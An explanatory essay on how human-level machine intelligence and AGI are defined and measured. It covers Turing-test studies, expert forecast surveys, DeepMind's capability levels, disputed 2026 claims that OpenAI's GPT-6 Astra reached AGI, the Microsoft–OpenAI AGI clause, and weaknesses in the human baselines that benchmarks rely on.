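# Human-level machine intelligence as a measure of AI capability, and why it is hard to measure

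## What "human-level machine intelligence" means

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a machine's ability to match people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, such as reading, calculating, planning and learning a new job. Unlike a processor's speed, this threshold can be defined only by comparison with particular people doing particular tasks. A system with broad, roughly human-level ability is more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers, companies and governments use both terms, but they do not all mean the same thing by them.

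Definitions of human-level machine intelligence fall into four kinds. Some require a machine to be able to pass for a person. Others compare the machine with the human brain or mind, with the range of cognitive tasks people can do, or with the paid work people do. These kinds came into use roughly in that order.

### Passing for a person

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to deserve discussion. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type their answers to an interrogator's questions, so that their looks and voices don't give them away. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before.

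The pass mark in this "imitation game" is therefore relative, because the machine has to fool interrogators as often as the man does. The number people usually quote comes from Turing's forecast, elsewhere in the paper, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. Textbooks nevertheless turned it into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges. The top award of the Loebner Prize, a contest founded in 1990, was to have a stricter standard. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), a program would have to fool half the judges over thirty minutes, with sound and pictures.

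Turing recognized that the game is weighted against the machine. A person pretending to be a computer would be given away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, so a machine might likewise think in its own way and still fail to pass for a person. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine did play well. On that reading, failing the game is only weak evidence that a machine can't think, though playing it well is still some evidence that it can. In one sample exchange in the paper, the unseen player takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong by a hundred.

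Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, now do well on the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat with a person and a program at the same time and then pick the human. Dolan (2026) reports the results in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person familiar with internet slang, and after five minutes interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same persona, 56% of the time. In a later run with fifteen-minute conversations and 205 new participants, interrogators picked GPT-5 59% of the time.

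Without the persona, GPT-4.5 dropped to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Those scores pass under the 30% rule from the textbooks but fail under the 50% standard that Jones and Bergen used.

Among the weaker programs in the study, interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21% of the time. GPT-4o could write software and summarise legal documents, while ELIZA could do neither, so a test that cannot separate them is a poor guide to breadth of ability. Interrogators tended to take spelling slips and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, which helps explain why the persona worked. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Critics had long suspected this. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) lists the complaints that the test is too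 behavioural, too dependent on language and cut off from the physical world.

The result also depends on the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, where the researchers had expected imitation to be harder. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Subtracting wrong from right and dividing by the total gives a score of 0.03, where guessing would give zero. But with only 36 games, the margin of error is about 0.3 either way, so judges with some real skill at spotting the machine could easily have produced the same score.

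People did better in group conversations that mixed several humans and several programs. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that they were 72% accurate, with the programs' messages averaging more than three times the length of the human ones. Machines were even less likely to pass as human in speech. In the English part of *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took human speakers to be human 86.7% of the time, but took no system to be human more than 37.8% of the time, though the systems were of GPT-4o's generation.

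### Rivalling the brain

The philosopher John Searle used the name "strong AI" in 1980 for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, with understanding of its own. In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare nine definitions and set strong AI aside as a threshold because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious or understands anything.

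The term "artificial general intelligence" goes back to *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud mainly wanted to warn that self-copying factories could destabilise relations between equally matched powers, but also thought advanced AI could have the same effect, because reliance on people, who tire, make mistakes and resist orders, limits the scale of arms production and war. The definition reflects this worry. It covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud's examples include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

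That sentence contains three requirements, and a machine could meet one without the others. Gubrud cared most about the last. He did not require the systems to be modelled on the brain or to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in the job. Morris and colleagues go further and leave the brain out of their definition, arguing that today's language models succeed without learning in a human-like way.

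Gubrud, who gave the first definition of AGI, also doubted that machines would ever be exactly at human level. A computer that reproduced human intelligence would not get tired, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling, so matching people would probably mean surpassing them. Gubrud expected AI to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

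### The breadth of what people can do

AGI became a popular term a few years later, for reasons that had little to do with war. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "AGI" as frustrated researchers' attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone working on narrower projects.

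Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel did the most to spread the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) among computer scientists, from 2001 on. They meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. This definition doesn't cover physical abilities or specify how the machine works. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, observe that it also doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Murray Shanahan, another AI researcher, defined an AGI as a system that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human can. A machine built with ten thousand skills but unable to learn another would do well by Legg and Goertzel's definition and badly by Shanahan's.

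Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence, which underlies all of these definitions. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many researchers explain this by a general factor in the human mind. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines, and that strength in one mental ability can come at the expense of another. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If Gopnik is right, "human level" refers to a set of separate levels rather than a single one. The objection matters less for definitions that only list tasks, since a machine can match people on those tasks whether or not a single faculty underlies them.

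### Doing people's jobs

Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, proposed in 2005 to replace Turing's test with an "employment test". In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, he wrote that programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" to pass, and that the fraction of jobs machines can do acceptably measures progress. His sample occupations, taken from an American job bank, included paralegal, geographer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. His reply to colleagues who might find this far too difficult was "After all, humans do all of those things." Many of the jobs need hands, so the test covers physical work, which the Legg and Goertzel definition leaves out.

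Nilsson later softened the condition so that people need only be able to automate the jobs, even if machines don't actually take them over. MIRI preferred this test to the other three it compared, and suggested a vocational exam for each job on a fixed list. It also noted that probably no single human could pass all those exams, although humans collectively do all those jobs. The test therefore sets the standard at the level of a whole workforce, well above that of any one worker.

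OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a stricter test than Nilsson's, which required only that machines do people's jobs acceptably. Morris and colleagues consider the focus on economic value a strength, but they note that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also doubt that OpenAI meant to include manual work, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. The wording has mattered financially. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether it had.

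Researchers who survey AI experts have also defined their threshold in terms of work. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who polled experts in 2012 and 2013, used the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Katja Grace and colleagues kept the phrase for their 2016 survey but defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is stricter and adds cost as a criterion. Both surveys abbreviate the phrase to HLMI, which also stands for "human-level machine intelligence", so a forecast of HLMI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

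More recent definitions change the same elements. *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on projects that last for months. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* brings back Turing's judge, who now designs several days of computer-based work, such as training for a call centre and then taking the calls. The machine passes if it does as well as a skilled human. METR also records definitions that require $100 billion in profit or 10% world economic growth. These don't compare the machine with a person, so a machine could meet them with abilities quite unlike ours.

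### Turning a definition into a measurement

Researchers need a test to tell whether a machine meets one of these definitions. They compare systems using a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GLUE, for example, has nine language tasks, such as recognising paraphrases and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the tasks given to the machine. For GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, the group was made up of non-experts, and *Beyond rating scales* counted 20 models above the human score in September 2022. Baselines are often lower than people expect. In the Chinese part of *Human or Machine?*, judges accepted real human speakers as human only 70% of the time, so a machine could have matched the human baseline while failing to convince judges 30% of the time.

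*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A bar exam has some validity as a test of would-be lawyers, but a program trained on similar questions may get the same mark as a human candidate without being able to do what the candidate can do. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, argues that this problem arises because the designers of such exams wanted to distinguish between people, and assumed that everyone taking them had the basic features of human intelligence.

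Chess shows how a test of machine intelligence can lose credibility. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They also cautioned, in a remark MIRI quotes too, that there might be a trick to it, as the wheel is a trick that does the work of a leg. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has complained that people redraw the borders of real intelligence whenever a machine crosses them. Sometimes they do, but with chess they had a good reason. Deep Blue played better than any human and had almost no other abilities, which is good evidence that a machine's skill at chess does not indicate much about what else it can do.

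The last distinction is between *performance*, what a system does on a test, and *competence*, the ability the test is meant to measure. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its imitation games with one set of instructions and 73% with another. The lower score reflected the instructions at least as much as any limit on the model's ability to imitate. A test can also overstate competence, when a high score comes from memory or a shortcut.

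### Five choices

Every claim that a machine has reached human level involves choices about people, tasks, conditions, scoring and inference. The experiments by Jones and Bergen illustrate these choices. The people were undergraduates at one university and paid volunteers from an online platform. Both groups served as interrogators and as the humans the machine was compared with. The students did slightly better, possibly because they could quiz each other about the campus. The task was typed small talk on any subject. The conditions were a limit of five or fifteen minutes and a persona the researchers wrote for the machine.

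Scoring was simple because there was only one task, and the score was the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine. A claim about general ability has to combine scores from many tasks, so someone must decide whether excellent algebra makes up for failure at planning a trip. Human performance offers no ready answer, because ability varies so much between people and between skills. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) thought this variety made a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI practically impossible, and settled for Nilsson's goal of automating most paid tasks.

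Jones and Bergen conclude that current systems can imitate people in short interactions, but they doubt that the Turing test is a good measure of intelligence. Inferring human-level intelligence from the 73% result requires the further premise that holding a natural conversation is evidence of intelligent behaviour. The games cannot establish this premise, which *Understanding Is a Process* identifies as an assumption of the Turing test.

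## How the choice of definition changes the verdict

### Every task or every job

AI researchers give very different dates for human-level machines depending on how the question describes them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. One group forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as in the 2016 survey as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

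These dates should nearly coincide. An occupation is either one complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Both questions came with instructions to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. If anything, jobs should be automated first, because people also do many tasks that nobody pays them for.

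Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, which also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but they mention several possibilities. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or have overlooked the instruction about adoption. If so, they were using their own definitions instead of the printed ones.

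The form of the question mattered too, though less. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, which produced a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years. The other half were given years and asked for probabilities, which produced a 50% chance in 34 years. That 17-year gap is much smaller than the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add an indirect estimate. They asked researchers how far their own area had moved towards human level during their careers, and extrapolated. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all jobs.

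In these forecasts, the respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that about three years later, OpenAI announced a proposed solution from an internal model to one of them, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem.

For a newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 about a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median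 year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests.

The experts' 2050 and the earlier survey's 2047 are not directly comparable, so their closeness doesn't show that three years of rapid progress left expectations unchanged. The newer definition is stricter about quality and looser about cost, and it doesn't mention physical work. The 2050 date is also for when panellists would agree, and they may take time to persuade. Because that date is conditional, the 80% must be multiplied by the even chance of 2050 or earlier, which gives only about a 40% chance by 2050.

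The forecasters in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a much earlier median date, 2030, for "human-level machine intelligence", defined there as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. These were different people from the ones Grace and colleagues surveyed, so the definition can't account for the whole difference. Their record doesn't settle which dates are more likely to be right, because those who expected the threshold by 2030 and those who expected it later had done about equally well at forecasting 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

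Even specialists mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the 69-year gap to wording, but describes the earlier milestone as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is Müller and Bostrom's definition, not the one Grace and colleagues used.

### Levels in place of a finish line

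Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose replacing the single threshold with a scale, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by how much of the driving the car does. Their scheme rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it does that well. The paper's examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
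|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
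| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

To reach a general level, a system must meet the standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The comparison group depends on the task. For English writing, it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore Emerging overall. They rate a system on what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because law and custom can prevent people from using a capable system.

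The common definitions of AGI fall far apart on this scheme. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, a view Morris and colleagues place at the Emerging level. They place Legg's and Shanahan's definitions at Competent and the one in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. The Forecasting Research Institute's 90th-percentile threshold would be Expert. Two people who use different definitions can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree by decades about when AGI arrived or will arrive.

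Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas sets the bar so low because he treats generality as separate from skill. For Agüera y Arcas, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. They were general because predicting the next word requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a system with that knowledge can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth has to come with performance. In their sense of the word, a model isn't yet general if it attempts mathematics but can't do it reliably.

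The scheme lacks a test. Morris and colleagues say that unambiguous grading would need a standard set of tasks, and they do not define "most" numerically. The scheme therefore does not automatically assign a new model a level, and the model's supporters and critics can each choose the tasks that suit them.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might one day trace the creation of AGI to this model. Brockman also told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, posted that "AGI has arrived". Neither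 Brockman nor Huang named a definition of AGI or a test for it.

There was a serious case that Astra had reached human-level intelligence. It operates a computer by itself, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets and web pages, often faster than a person can. It also did well in unfamiliar puzzle games that earlier models could barely play, scoring 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark under the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. Deep Blue had no comparable abilities. In 2025, a writer in Scientific American reported a friend's argument that most people in 1995 would have called the systems of 2025 humanlike in intelligence, and that only the standard had changed. That argument is a good reply to people who add a new requirement after each success, but it is weaker against those who wanted more from the start, such as Nilsson, who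 asked for machines that could do ordinary jobs.

AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded to Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra's public results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Astra came close to the maximum on the puzzle games and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, where it scored 97.6%. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Its scores were lower on Agents' Last Exam (59.3%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%), Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions (57.2%), and AutomationBench (41.4%).

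These results are hard to sort into passes and failures because none of the tests has an agreed score that marks the start of general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle games, warns that a perfect score on them would not prove AGI.

Astra has no results on some of the older proposals. AGI Society relies on evidence from previous GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Jones and Bergen's games, for instance, used models such as GPT-4.5. Astra may well be better than its predecessors at passing for a person, but that is an inference. AGI Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Its list of proposals includes Nilsson's employment test and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine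 must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Scores for work on a screen can't show whether a machine would pass either test.

The comparison also depends on which system the claim is about. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra put it into a form a computer can check and verified it. The solution is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof.

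### The same evidence under different definitions

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts the claim that AGI has arrived. The research firm had defined AGI in August 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. Forrester counts tool-building as achieved because Astra wrote its own software libraries during the puzzle games. It counts learning as only just achieved, because Astra loses what it learns at the end of a session, and calls collaboration the weakest of the three.

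Forrester calls this first stage "competent", a word that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use, but the two standards are quite different. Forrester's competent AGI works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, while Google DeepMind's matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A system could easily meet the first standard and miss the second, and "general" is an odd word for a system that only has to work in a specific domain.

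The verdict is less clear if intelligence means the ability to learn efficiently, as François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, defines it. Astra picked up the rules of new games quickly, but Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects to how much training it needed to get that far. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. Astra is a fast learner if only the time spent in the game counts, but a very slow one if its training on a large part of the internet counts as well.

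OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares Astra with several meanings of AGI and finds that public evidence doesn't yet show it meets this one. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejects OpenAI's standard. She told Information Age that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A change in the labour market could therefore alter the verdict even if the machine stayed the same.

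Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applies the most demanding standard, which is that a machine must match all human cognitive abilities. Walsh would be amazed if Astra met it, and promised to "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but it would be weak evidence against the claim that Astra matches most of them, which is all that Morris and colleagues require for Competent AGI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also asks for the full range of human abilities, and wants them to be reasonably consistent, so that great skill in one setting doesn't make up for incompetence in another.

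Hassabis has also proposed testing invention by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers this kind of originality the main thing still missing. The Navier–Stokes proof is remarkable, but it doesn't quite meet this standard because mathematicians had already posed the problem and said what would count as an answer. Ben Goertzel thinks Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

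People with different definitions of AGI would go on disagreeing about a machine that met some of those definitions and not others, however capable it was. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) is therefore wrong to argue that the dispute would be over if a machine had really crossed the threshold. Shortly before Brockman's remarks, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here or at least close.

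### Ten tasks, set in advance

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester, Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He pointed instead to a bet with a fixed list of tasks and a deadline.

In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage set out the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected much faster progress than Marcus did. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

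They expect ordinary adults to be able to do four of the tasks:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventions
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two tasks call for a human expert:

- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
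- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description

The last four are at the limit of what the most able people can do:

- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

A panel of judges chosen by both sides will decide the bet, and may consult anyone. The judges are to consider what is feasible at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten separate systems with one skill each would not win.

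The pass mark is very high. A machine that could do all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need at least two of the last four, which very few people could do. Forrester complains that several tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and that Marcus, who had helped to write a separate definition of AGI, switched to the harder list when answering Huang. The complaint is fair if the list is meant to mark the lower boundary of AGI. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that seven would show its absence. The list can therefore support Marcus's point that Huang hadn't proved the claim, but a low score wouldn't prove Huang wrong.

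Astra's record is relevant to at least two of the tasks. The ARC games test something close to learning a new video game, though the bet covers almost any game. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of conversion the last task requires, but that task demands 20 correct conversions out of 20, with papers from different areas of mathematics. The prizewinning books and films will depend much more on the judges' taste.

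Forrester and Marcus both wrote down their criteria before Astra existed, so neither can be accused of inventing a standard to fit the model. They still reached opposite conclusions about Huang's claim. Fixing a definition in advance prevents people from changing it later, but they can still disagree about which definition to choose.

### When money depended on the answer

For several years, Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on what would count as AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies", and the partnership came to include a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. In 2023, according to documents later reported in the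 press, the companies defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion.

That profit figure can be checked against a company's accounts, but it is a peculiar measure of intelligence because profit also depends on prices, costs and competitors. A model that qualifies in a market with no rivals could fall short in a crowded one.

The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so neither was well placed to judge. Three things depended on the outcome:

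- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive sale of access to its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Other rights no longer depended on it. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. The announcement gave no definition for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the companies said only that they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether it had been reached.

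Those terms lasted about six months, until Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

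Brockman confirmed this at the Astra launch in September. When a reporter asked whether "Welcome to the AGI era" was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or spiritual concept. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on the panel's answer.

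## Which humans serve as the reference

Most definitions of AGI require a machine to match people without specifying which people. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that the definitions used by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google could refer to the best person at each task, someone picked at random, or an average over all humanity. Sometimes the comparison seems to be with many people working together. Researchers have to settle on a reference group before they can measure human-level performance, because they need to know whom to test.

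### How researchers make a human baseline

The language benchmark SuperGLUE shows the usual steps for measuring human performance. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports hiring crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, at an average of $23.75 an hour. The workers read instructions and a list of common questions, then labelled up to 30 practice examples. Only those who finished five practice jobs and scored at or above the median took the real test. Five of them answered each example, and the researchers used the majority answer as the human answer.

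The human baseline is therefore the majority vote of five people from the better-performing half of a trained crowd. If each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. In practice, people tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is smaller, but a model could still score above the typical person in the group and below the majority vote.

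The human scores from this procedure also came from a small sample of questions, which *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) puts at 100 test examples per task. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about six points either way, so a model's lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Pay also differed between SuperGLUE's tasks and averaged only $3.60 an hour for one of them, which gave people little reason to spend extra time on hard questions.

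Training and screening participants can change the human score considerably. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024), five untrained undergraduates scored 81% on 20 questions from a benchmark of language models' weaknesses. After training, they averaged 90.2% on 100 questions, or 92.5% without the one student who had failed a follow-up test. The size of the gain is uncertain because the first round had only 20 questions and the researchers scored the two rounds slightly differently. Still, a model that scored 85% would be above these students before training and below them afterwards.

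Time limits can matter just as much. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about pictures. They answered 66.9% correctly when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look at the picture for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the human score in the first condition and 6 did in the second.

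Kang and colleagues also compared their results with published human scores. For V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published score was 98.95%, but their own participants reached only 60.6% in the best condition. The two studies differed in answer format and number of questions, and Kang's participants couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. The published score was only meant to show that people could solve the task, so it is misleading to reuse it as the human level.

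Readers usually can't check for such problems. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind and found no human baseline in 52. Another 28 gave a human score but not how many people it was based on. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues looked at the problem more widely in *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency* (2025). They drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline, and used it to review 115 studies. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, list some of the pervasive faults that such reviews have documented:

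- small samples, or samples of whoever was easy to recruit
- different test questions for the people and the models
- no statement of uncertainty

The 5.1% human error rate long quoted for the image benchmark ImageNet came from one person, which is an extreme case of the first fault.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for much of the missing information. It says evaluators should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had, and what time and resources they were given. Evaluators should also describe any differences between the human test and the machine's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and say what they used instead.

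These faults can bias the human score in either direction. Low pay, poor instructions and hurried viewing lower it, which makes a model look better, while screening and majority votes raise it. A reader who knows only that "humans scored 85%" can't tell whether that figure is too high or too low.

### Above one group and below another

Even a carefully made baseline describes only the group it came from. An average adult is a sensible reference for claims about ordinary human ability, though someone must decide whom to include in the average. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2026), for instance, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A trained professional is a better reference for claims about whether a machine can do a job. The best expert shows the most that any individual has achieved, but this reference is unstable because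 testing more people tends to produce a higher top score, partly through luck.

For example, in spring 2026 a bot that combined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service entered the Metaculus Cup, a regular contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But only 54 of those people had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 33rd among them, below the middle.

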